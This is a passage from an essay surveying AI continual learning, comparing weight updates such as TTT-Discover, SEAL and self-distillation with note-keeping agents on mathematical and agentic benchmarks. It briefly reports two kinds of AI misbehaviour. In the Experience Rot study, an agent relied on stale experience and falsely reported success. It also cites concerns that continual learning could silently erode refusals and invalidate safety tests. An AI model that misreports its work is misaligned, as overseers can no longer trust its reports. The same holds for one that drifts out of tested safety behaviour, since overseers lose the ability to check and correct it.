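
There can't be 12 elements. We start a collection with the move that changes nothing. This is a move because making any move twice changes nothing, and by Lemma 2 the two together count as a single move. If some move *m* is missing, we add it and all its combinations with moves already in the collection. These are also moves by Lemma 2, and adding them doubles the size of the collection. Repeating this until no move is missing always gives a power of 2, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, so there can't be 12 moves. By Lemma 1, there are as many elements as moves.

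A researcher could give one copy of a model this definition and the two lemmas as text in its context, and train another copy on the same text. A third copy would get only the question, to check that it can't be answered without knowing what a tarn is. The researcher could also change the first rule so that a move must be made three times to cancel out. Tarns with eight elements exist under the original rule but not under the new one, so a model that follows the text should change its answer. If the copy with the text in context passed these checks, it would have used a definition that its weights had never stored, which would refute the claim that every new definition has to be learned in the weights.

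It would not show that the model had learned a new way of thinking. A mathematician would quickly notice that the moves of a tarn form a group, which students usually meet early in a mathematics degree. Every element of this group cancels itself, and the possible sizes of such groups are well known. A model could translate the problem into group theory and recall the answer from its training, without using either lemma. New mathematical concepts are always defined in terms of older ones, so novelty here is a matter of degree and depends on how much harder the work would be without the new concept.

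The example is also only a page long. In a textbook, each chapter's concepts may depend on those in the chapter before. A model with the book in its context might have to keep working back through the definitions, while a model trained on the book might use the latest concepts as easily as a mathematician uses groups. To test Byrnes's prediction, the researcher could add one chapter at a time and see whether the copy with the text in its context falls behind the trained copy. Success with tarns is little evidence of when this would happen, or of whether a model would think of inventing tarns at all.

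### Old concepts in the proofs of 2026

Premise 4 limits breakthroughs only if they need concepts that a model did not learn in training. Mathematicians have checked this for one of the most important results of 2026, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI released in October. The hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, but Maksym Radziwiłł, who developed some of the techniques used in the proof, said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it also partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

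So old concepts were enough to reach an important result that experts had thought would need new ones. Byrnes could accept this without changing his mind, because he is asking whether models could build a new science over many years. But it weakens the argument that models will rarely make breakthroughs, because even if premise 4 is true, nobody can tell in advance which famous problems it puts out of reach. A finished proof also leaves out the search that produced it, so the model may have tried unfamiliar ideas that it did not need in the end.

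Other proofs have been harder to judge. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not. That seems too strong for the quasi-Riemann result, which number theorists have analyzed and are learning from. Their criticism fits the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis much better. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge published that proof in Lean with no paper to explain it. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

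There are only hints about what kind of ideas the Riemann proof uses. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes looking for a mathematical setting in which two ideas might work together. That sounds more like combining ideas than inventing a concept, but it describes how he guided the search, not what is in the 17 million lines of code. The code may eventually provide a better answer, because a Lean proof has to state every definition it uses. Mathematicians could look for definitions that are new to them and that large parts of the proof depend on. They would then have to work out whether each one is a new idea or an old one under another name.

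## Updating a model's weights from its own work

A model that writes good notes still begins each session with the same weights. Byrnes thinks this keeps it from building new knowledge. The obvious remedy is to train the model on the work it has just done, and researchers know several ways to do this. In January 2026 one group trained a model on its own attempts at mathematical and engineering problems, and the model beat the best known results on most of them. But companies rarely train released models this way, except in a few products such as Cursor's.

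### Why released models stay frozen

A network stores its knowledge across many weights, and most weights contribute to many abilities. Training on new material changes weights that old abilities rely on, and nothing in the new material restores them. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. The model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. The score still fell by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, known as an adapter.

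Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new, but the more a model has learned, the more old material they have to include.

An afternoon's work also gives the model little to learn from. Ordinary training data repeats the same fact in many different sentences, whereas a user may mention it once. Lin's team had to fill each training step with paraphrases of a single fact. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a short passage, and the share of questions about it that the model could answer from memory rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

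Some of the work will be wrong, too. The transcript of the afternoon spent on the lemma includes two hours of an argument that fails. Training that made everything in the transcript more probable would make the model more likely to try that argument again. Someone has to separate the good steps from the bad ones, and a model that could do this reliably would have spent less time on the failed argument.

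Giving every user different weights would also raise costs, because a company could no longer save money by running many people's requests through one copy of the weights at the same time. Adapters partly solve this, since each takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer, but they suit small changes better than large ones.

A model also needs to be tested again after its weights change. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, explains how this could happen. A model may refuse certain requests because of how it classifies them. If it later learns to classify them differently, it may stop refusing, even though nobody trained it to.

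### Training on one open problem

Most of these difficulties shrink if the new weights have to work for only one problem. Test-time training updates a model's weights while the model works on a particular problem, and the updated model doesn't need to be good at anything else. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such system, TTT-Discover.

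Paul Erdős posed one of their problems in 1955. It involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups, then subtracting each number in the second group from each number in the first. The aim is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice. The split {1, 4} and {2, 3} is better because all four differences are distinct. For large *n*, mathematicians want to know how small a fraction of *n* the count for the most common difference can be. Anyone who finds a good way to split the numbers proves an upper bound on that fraction.

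TTT-Discover repeats four steps:

1. It picks eight earlier solutions from a store, favouring good ones but also giving chances to those it has rarely used.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each starting point, or 512 in all. An attempt consists of reasoning followed by a program, which for Erdős's problem constructs a new solution or improves the old one.
3. A computer runs the programs and scores the results.
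4. The system stores the results and adjusts an adapter so that the best attempts become more probable.

After 50 rounds, it returns the best solution it has found. By then the model has made 25,600 attempts and generated about 400 million tokens. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore tries to raise

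log E[*e*^(*βR*)],

where *R* is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts from the same starting point, and *β* sets how much extra weight the best scores get. Suppose a cautious approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The average favours the cautious approach, by 1 to 0.2. With *β* = 5, the formula gives 5 for the cautious approach and about 7.7 for the risky one, so training would favour the risk. With *β* = 1 it would still favour caution. Yuksekgonul's team found that no single value of *β* worked well everywhere, so the system sets it separately for each starting point, limiting how far an update can move the model. A penalty also discourages the model from straying too far from its original behaviour, which is the only protection against forgetting.

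The researchers compared the trained model with the same model left frozen, which made 25,600 separate attempts from scratch:

| Task | Best earlier result | Frozen model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
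| Program for an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

(The two autocorrelation problems also ask for a function that makes a certain quantity as small or as large as possible.)

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a model with fixed weights rewrites programs, held the earlier record on Erdős's problem. TTT-Discover improved the record by sixteen times as much as AlphaEvolve had, but the frozen model also beat AlphaEvolve and achieved over a third of TTT-Discover's improvement. Mathematicians have proved that the true value is above 0.379005, and AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover together closed less than 3% of the gap between that figure and the best human bound.

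The chip program is a more impressive result. It speeds up a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The organisers of the contest it came from said it followed a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. In a second chip contest, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry. The biologist who reviewed the noise-removal result warned that a better score on such a benchmark may not lead to new biological insights.

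Yuksekgonul's team also ran the chip task with and without each part of the system. The best running times, in microseconds, were:

| | Starting from stored solutions | Starting from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Weights frozen | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. Stored solutions helped a great deal even with frozen weights, but the system beat the best human time of 1,371 only when it had both. The training objective also mattered. With stored solutions and ordinary training for the average score, the best time was 1,986, hardly better than with no training. These results come from one task, and the researchers report only the best program from each run, but they are fairly good evidence that keeping earlier progress helps a model, whether or not its weights change.

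### Trained weights against frozen ones

The frozen model in the main comparison had no record of its earlier attempts, so it was a weak baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger one in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* They kept TTT-Discover's search and its store of solutions but replaced the training with two sets of notes, which the model updates as it works while its weights stay fixed. One set holds practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common programming error, and the other holds ideas that have raised scores.

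The notes did better than the published weight-training results on all five mathematical tasks, some of which came from a similar system called ThetaEvolve. On Erdős's problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380862. In three tests with a smaller model, the notes needed 83% to 85% less computing than training. Combining notes with training gave worse results than notes alone on the two tasks where Liu's team tried it.

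This is evidence against the fourth premise, that text in the context can't replace learning in the weights, at least for problems where a program can score each attempt. It isn't conclusive, because Liu's team took the scores for training alone from earlier papers. The margins are also very small. On Erdős's problem, the score was 0.000014 better with notes than with training. The frozen gpt-oss-120b scored 0.380906 in Yuksekgonul's test and 0.380945 in Liu's, a difference nearly three times as large. The two tests used different search methods, but chance may have affected all of these scores.

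Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, found a more basic problem with a different kind of training, which makes random changes to a model's weights and then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. On the task of packing 26 circles into a square, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. A model with frozen weights that repeatedly edited the best program it had found did better. The result shows that a model can improve on average while becoming less likely to discover anything, though it may not apply to TTT-Discover, whose objective is meant to prevent this.

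Two papers from October 2026 describe an intermediate approach, in which the main model stays frozen and a separate model is trained to suggest improvements. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a system that freezes the large model that writes the solutions and trains only a small one that suggests what to change. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also trains a separate model to propose improvements. Training a small model to make suggestions takes much less compute than training the large model that writes the solutions.

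A more serious limitation of TTT-Discover is that it needs a score that rises gradually, and Lean only accepts or rejects a proof of the lemma. If all 512 attempts fail, they all score zero, and the system has no basis for making any of them more probable. The model could fail like this for 50 rounds and learn nothing, even if one attempt was only a line short of a proof.

One way around this is to train the model on easier versions of the problem. Yuksekgonul's team mention AlphaProof, a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, it had a language model write easier versions, then trained on those. For the lemma, the easier versions might concern simpler forbidden patterns, and the model would succeed at some of them. It is much harder to choose a series of easier versions for a famous open problem, because mathematicians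 may not know which simpler questions are relevant.

### Keeping new facts and skills

Other researchers want the new weights to last. They have to deal with forgetting directly, and their methods differ in which weights change and what the model learns from:

| Method | What changes | What it learns from | Protection against forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written training text | An adapter | Statements the model writes about a passage | None built in |
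| Sparse memory | A few entries in a large table | New text | Avoids entries that ordinary text uses |
| Self-distillation | The model's ordinary weights | Its own behaviour when shown an example | Stays close to what it already does |
| Documents to adapters | An adapter made by a second network | One reading of a document | Original weights stay fixed |
| Nested Learning | Blocks that change at different speeds | Incoming text | Some blocks change only rarely |
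| Sleep-like consolidation | New weights added to slower blocks | The model's own outputs | Old weights stay fixed while new ones train |

Zweiger's system, SEAL, addresses the shortage of examples. The model reads a passage and writes a list of inferences from it, and the system trains an adapter on the list. Lampinen's team similarly added a model's inferences to its training texts. SEAL also trains copies of the model on different lists, tests each copy on questions about the passage, and trains the model to write more lists like the successful ones.

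Training on the model's first lists raised its accuracy when answering without the passage from 32.7% to 39.7%. After two rounds of rewards, its accuracy was 47.0%, slightly higher than it reached with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as SEAL learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. The rewards also require questions with known answers for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, though it might then misunderstand a passage and reward itself for learning the misunderstanding.

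Lin's method, sparse memory, is designed to leave most of the model unchanged. It replaces one layer with a table of a million entries, of which the model looks up only a few for each token. Some entries help with grammar and are used in nearly every sentence, while others are used mainly for a particular subject. To teach the model a new fact, the system updates only the 500 entries that the model looks up unusually often for the new text. The model's score on general questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training and 71% for LoRA, and it learned at least as many of the new facts. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that such tables can also work in models trained without them.

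Self-distillation uses a model's in-context learning to train its weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) run the same model in two roles. The student's prompt contains only a question, while the teacher's also contains an expert's answer. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own responses, its behaviour changes less than if it were trained to copy the expert's text.

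On a test of using software tools, the model chose the correct action 42% of the time alone and every time when it could see the expert's answer. Its reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases the researchers checked, so it had done more than copy the answer. They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas a model trained to copy the experts' answers got worse at each task once it moved on. *iSDFT* (2026) describes a later version in which the student moves only part of the way towards the teacher.

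In one round of self-distillation, the student can't learn much that the teacher doesn't already do with the example in its context. If Byrnes is right that a model can't understand a really new science from a textbook in its context, the student would at first fail to understand it too. Repeated rounds might do better, since each would start from slightly improved weights, but Shenfeld's experiment doesn't test this.

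Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Sakana AI, avoids a separate training run for each document. A second network, trained in advance, reads a document and outputs an adapter. With this adapter, the main model can answer questions about the document without having it in the context. Storing a document is therefore quick, and removing the adapter restores the original model. The second network is trained to reproduce what the main model would do with the document in context, so this method also depends on how well the main model understands what it reads.

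### Fast and slow weights

*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, proposes a middle ground between a context that changes with every token and weights that never change. In its design, blocks of weights update at different speeds. A fast block might change after every few hundred tokens and a slow one after many thousands. New material first affects the fast blocks, and some of it reaches the slow ones later.

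In one test, models had to learn to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training. An ordinary model that read about one and then the other lost most of what it had gained on the first. A version with three speeds of memory did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea was already around and that such models were "probably just" forgetting a little less.

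Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a period in which the model takes in nothing new. Before a fast block changes, the system adds new weights to a slower block and trains only those until the model behaves much as it did before the change. This copies what the fast block had learned into more lasting storage. In a second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model writes its own training text and learns to write text that improves its answers, as in SEAL.

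On SEAL's test of questions about short passages, the best version scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL. A version without dreaming scored 35.7% and the untrained model scored 31.9%, so most of the improvement came from the self-written text. While dreaming, the system also switches on randomly chosen parts of the network, which is meant to mix unrelated knowledge. Leaving out this step, which is a little like Gwern's daydreaming loop, lowered the score by less than one point.

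The comparison with sleep is limited, because Wagner's sleepers noticed something new, whereas Behrouz's system rehearses and reorganises what the model has recently read. The experiments don't test whether this process would bring the model closer to solving an open problem.

### The overhang claim

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, models already have two kinds of memory that surpass any person's, their training and their context, but lack a connection between them. The essay argues that AI could advance suddenly if methods like Nested Learning can connect the two in large models and no other major obstacle appears, because everything else would already be in place. "Overhang" here means a store of unused ability.

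Scale is the first reason for doubt. The largest model the essay mentions training from scratch with these methods had 1.3 billion weights, and researchers adapted an existing one with 8 billion. Both are far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, which has an estimated trillion. Methods often behave differently in larger models, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more than smaller ones. The overhang essay itself points out that separate weights for each user would be expensive, and predicts that the first uses will be ones where many people can share an update or where a company will pay for its own model.

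A commenter on the essay argues that the main obstacle is a lack of suitable data. Books and web pages contain few records of someone failing, getting feedback and changing their approach, so a model has little chance to learn how to learn from experience. Another commenter replies that such data will come from use of the model after release. That data would help only if it contains some sign of which attempts were good.

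That is probably the hardest problem for research. Every method here that improved a model's work relied on a check, such as a test score, an expert's answer or questions with known answers. The most valuable lesson from the afternoon on the lemma might be that a certain kind of argument tends to lose a logarithm. No program can score that lesson when the model learns it, and its value may become clear only months later, on another problem. Bing Liu similarly says that current methods still depend on people to give the model neatly packaged data. A system that learned like a person would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

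A supporter of the overhang claim can answer that mathematics has more ways to check results than most fields. Lean can confirm each lemma, and a system could reward lemmas that later proofs use. The reward would come only after a lemma had been used, and it would miss ideas that nobody had stated formally. But it is a more promising signal than most researchers outside mathematics have.

### From hours to months

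Weight updates have produced better solutions to single problems in less than a day. Liu and colleagues report that a TTT-Discover run on Erdős's problem with a small model took about twelve hours, not counting the time to score its attempts. Updates have also stored a thousand facts, the contents of 200 passages and three skills in succession. None of these results shows a model building an understanding of a subject over months, which is what Byrnes's argument is about.

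The crucial question is whether learning from one problem makes a model better at the next. TTT-Discover doesn't test this, because it was designed to find one good solution, regardless of what else the model could do. Its program for the H100 chip also ran faster than the human entries on three other chips, which shows that the program was good but not that the model had become a better programmer. A direct test would train a model on one open problem, then compare it with an untrained copy on a related problem that was new to both. If the trained model did better, and its advantage grew over a long series of problems, that would be the beginning of the kind of learning that Byrnes thinks models lack. Including a second untrained copy with good notes would show whether the weights had to change at all.

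Experts disagree about when such learning will arrive, and some doubt that it matters. In January 2026, Transformer reported that Amodei had said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected a major change in how models learn and thought the solution was only a handful of big papers away. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on Nested Learning, doubted that his own work was enough. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thought developers would get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it" by continuing to enlarge current systems, without a new way of learning.

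With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not visibly come true in the best-known chatbots, which still rely on stored text to remember past work. Anthropic may have made more progress in private. But AI also solved problems this year that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The people who thought weight-based learning had to come first were therefore wrong about mathematics, unless the systems that solved those problems were already learning in ways their developers have not described.

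## Notes and files as a substitute for memory

The usual alternative to changing a model's weights is to store text for the next session to read. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent as a continual learner if it uses its experience to update its stored state, its weights or both, so an agent that keeps notes qualifies. Whether it can build on its own work for months depends on how much of that work it records and how well a new session can use the notes.

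### One cycle of work

The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes Anthropic's approach for agents working on jobs far too long for one context window, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack. The first session turns the request into files, including a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. Flags record which features pass their tests. According to Anthropic, later sessions build one feature at a time, and each leaves files from which the next can continue.

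The same cycle would suit the lemma about graphs, but information can go missing or change at every stage:

| Stage | On the lemma | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The model tries induction and sampling, then finds the reduction to bipartite graphs | It misjudges why an attempt failed |
| Summarise | As the window fills, a short summary replaces the early pages | The summary omits the step where the factor of log *n* enters |
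| Write notes | The model records the reduction and both failures | It records a guess as a fact |
| Retrieve | The next session searches the notes for anything relevant | The search misses a note that uses different words |
| Act | The model starts on the bipartite case | It trusts a wrong note or overlooks a right one |
| Revise | The model adds its new findings and tidies the file | It deletes a detail that turns out to matter |

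Small losses add up when a model rewrites its notes after every session. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites. Adding to the notes without rewriting them avoids this, but the file keeps growing and later sessions have more to search.

Developers also try to delay the point at which the model has to summarise. *LOCA-bench* (2026) compares several methods, such as deleting old material by rule, telling the model how much of its context window is left, and letting it write code that processes a long search result and returns only the answer. The approaching limit can itself affect the work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its window filled up. The engineers made the surrounding program restart the model with a fresh context, and they cite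 this as a fix that can become outdated as models improve.

### A notebook without its author

Scientists keep notebooks too, but they usually remember writing them. A few words next to a sketch can remind them of an afternoon's reasoning, including doubts they didn't write down. A new session of a model has only the notes, so it is more like someone who takes over a project after the previous researcher has left.

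The notes are hard to write because the model has to separate what it learned during the session from what any new session would already know, then predict how a reader who missed the session will interpret each sentence. It may also fail to notice that something is worth recording. Wiles probably made this mistake with the primes he later used to repair his proof.

The model does have some advantages over a newcomer. It has the same weights as the model that wrote the notes, so it has the same background knowledge and will probably understand the same shorthand, though it may also miss the same mistakes. It can read a few hundred pages of notes at the start of every session, which no scientist would do each morning. People also forget, so a ten-year-old notebook can puzzle the person who wrote it.

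### The case for good notes

Some people argue that a long context and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, a view sometimes called prosaic continual learning. In the simplest version, the model finishes a task and then writes short memories that always stay in the context window and longer documents that stay on disk until needed.

A model might be able to keep roughly 50 days of memories in its context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day, and each adds 1,000 tokens of permanent memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can start with the same memories and compress them. Most memories could also be much shorter, because they only need to point to a document.

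Supporters of this view think people depend on long-term memory partly because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A model that can keep a million tokens in its context window may not have the same need. They also expect models to get better at taking notes, because developers can train them to. A model would write notes after one task, a fresh copy would use those notes on other tasks, and the training would reward success on all the tasks. Some tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note.

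That training scheme is a proposal, but two findings give the general view some support. Newer models have made progress at Epoch AI's board game, and notes worked slightly better than training in Liu's tests.

Supporters of this view accept that notes only give a model information, and that any gain in general ability has to wait for the next model. Notes may be enough for a job in which the model mainly lacks facts about a company, such as where it keeps its documents, but research may need more. Critics point out that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but shows no sign of learning to play like the best humans that way. This is close to Byrnes's objection.

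### Agents with and without notes

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that wrote lessons for themselves as they worked through a series of tasks. After each task, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded and extracted a few general lessons, each with a title, a one-line description and some advice. Before the next task, the system looked up the most relevant lessons and added them to the agent's instructions.

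Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built up a longer "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. One model does the tasks, a second works out lessons from the results, and a third proposes small changes to the playbook, which ordinary code then merges. (In the main experiments, copies of the same model play all three parts.)

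| Test | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Using websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Using websites | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Fixing software | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Fixing software | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Using everyday apps | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.4% |

The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Ouyang and colleagues. In Zhang's experiment, the system had access to the correct answers to its practice tasks. Without those answers it still scored 57.2%, because the apps' responses showed whether its code had worked.

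The gains are useful, and in Ouyang's tests the agents with notes also needed fewer steps. But the models are from 2025, and the tasks were separate jobs involving the same websites or similar code. An agent that learns where a shopping site keeps its order history isn't making progress on one hard problem.

Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, comes closer. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions of up to twelve hours, in which about 200 separate agent runs analyse a dataset and search the literature. In each cycle, the system carries out up to ten tasks and adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which its developers call a world model. It uses this record to choose the next tasks. In an average session, the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, much more than fits in one context window.

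In one run, Kosmos received measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. An early analysis showed that the largest changes involved nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Later analyses examined whether the cells were making new nucleotides or recycling old ones, and Kosmos concluded that they were recycling. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it. Kosmos could not properly rule out that the cells were making new nucleotides, because the data showed how much of each substance was present but not how fast the cells were making it.

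Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations of the two together. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 tested. More cycles also use more computing, so we can't tell from this how much the shared record contributed.

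### Long contexts and lost detail

Even if a model's context window is large enough to hold everything without notes, the model may use such a long context poorly. *GenericAgent* (2026) cites research showing that models have more trouble finding information in the middle of a long text than near either end, and that irrelevant material competes for their attention.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, tested a small GPT-5 model on chains of linked tasks, giving it either the full record of its earlier sessions or one of several memory systems. In a web search test, each session added another condition, and the sessions produced about 120,000 tokens per chain. The model solved 6% of the chains with the full record in its context and 28% with a simple keyword search over the same record. The full record worked better on a shopping test with about a third as much text, where the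 model got 58% of the steps correct, compared with an average of 41% with systems that stored condensed notes.

A model that condenses its notes can also lose most of them at once. Zhang and colleagues studied an older system in which a model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. To avoid such losses, Zhang and colleagues designed their own system to make small changes to separate entries.

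### Old errors in new work

Notes also preserve mistakes, and deleting a mistaken note may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error could return. An agent writes a faulty rule, follows it on the next task and stores a record of what it did. When it later draws new rules from that record, the error may reappear even if the original rule has been deleted. The paper's system therefore keeps only the records. For each task, it either uses them directly or derives advice from them and discards it afterward.

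The study tested three open models on simulated household chores, shopping and science experiments. An ordinary agent with no memory of earlier tasks succeeded about 41% of the time on average. Stored rules raised this to 49.0%, stored records to 53.5%, and records with temporary advice to 59.9%. In the most extreme comparison, on household chores with the model Llama 4 Scout, success was 54.7% when the system discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept the advice for later tasks. The evidence that errors return in new rules is weaker because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

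A single bad note can greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. *StateWise* (2026) tested 150 cases in which one record was crucial. The success rate was 80.7% with the correct record, 45.3% with the record removed, and slightly lower still with a corrupted one. Notes that were right when the agent wrote them can also mislead it. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) used 76 programming tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without memory. When agents had access to notes from earlier work, it traced 115 failures to those notes. Agents tended to adopt an old solution without checking whether it fitted the new task.

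*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by changing a tool after the agent had learned to use it. In one case, a calendar stopped accepting a field called "attendees" and required "guests" instead. The tool's current description listed the new name, but the agent used the old one, created an event with nobody in it and reported success. In tests where the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience.

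The experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation before acting; at most 6% did so. Telling them that the service had changed barely helped. Having them inspect the result afterwards worked much better, but more than doubled the number of model calls. Out-of-date experience did less damage when it was kept in notes than when the whole earlier conversation stayed in the context.

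Notes on mathematics are safer in one respect, because a proved lemma does not go out of date. But an agent that stops checking its notes will also trust claims that were wrong from the start. Lean can rule out such errors in a lemma, but not in an informal remark about why sampling fails.

### When the work is its own record

A program or a long proof also carries information from one session to the next, since whoever extends it can read what is already there. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent received a new requirement and its own code so far, but not the conversation in which it had written that code.

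In one problem, an agent has to write a program that searches other programs. The first step covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python must later either rewrite much of it or patch it, and each patch makes the next one harder.

None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote code that passed all the tests, old and new, at 14.8% of the steps. The share of the code's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths rose in 77% of the runs, and the proportion of redundant code rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 human projects. When the agents were told to write cleaner code, they started with better code, but it got worse at the same rate.

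Newer models may do better, but not consistently. On average, tangled functions held about half of the complexity in code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but their share was higher for Claude Opus 4.7 (76%) than for Opus 4.5 (70%). The agents were also told only to solve the problem and keep track of software dependencies. A file explaining the design might have helped, because code often doesn't show why a programmer made a choice. A long Lean proof could have the same weakness. Even if every step is correct, a model in a later session might have trouble finding the part it needs or seeing how to extend the proof.

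### Lemmas, failed routes and judgment

Written records probably preserve lemmas best. He et al. built 40 tests from mathematics papers, each a chain of 2 to 16 questions leading through a paper's intermediate results to its main claim. The small GPT-5 model answered the final question correctly 21% of the time with its full record in context. Systems that mostly retrieved passages from the record averaged 23%, and systems that condensed it into notes averaged 16%. These gaps are small for a test with only 40 chains, but retrieval also did better than condensed notes in the physics tests. An exact statement of a lemma is more useful than a summary, because leaving out one condition can make the lemma false. Success still fell as the chains got longer, whichever system the model used.

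Notes can also preserve failed routes, if they explain the failure. In one of Ouyang's tests, agents succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures added. With a different system, designed to store only successful routines, adding failures lowered the rate from 44.4% to 42.2%. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) suggests why both kinds of lessons are useful. Lessons from failures led agents to consider a wider range of tools, lessons from successes helped them choose more precisely, and agents did best with both.

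Skill is harder to write down. Ouyang's lessons helped with new tasks, so written advice can do some of what practice does. But *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule that helps with one kind of task can do harm when the system retrieves it for every task. *REM* (2026) adds that stored experience rarely builds on itself in practice, and that the value of a note depends on what the agent is doing when it reads it. A model could write that sampling arguments often lose a logarithm, but it almost certainly knew that already, and the skill is in noticing early that a particular argument is about to lose one.

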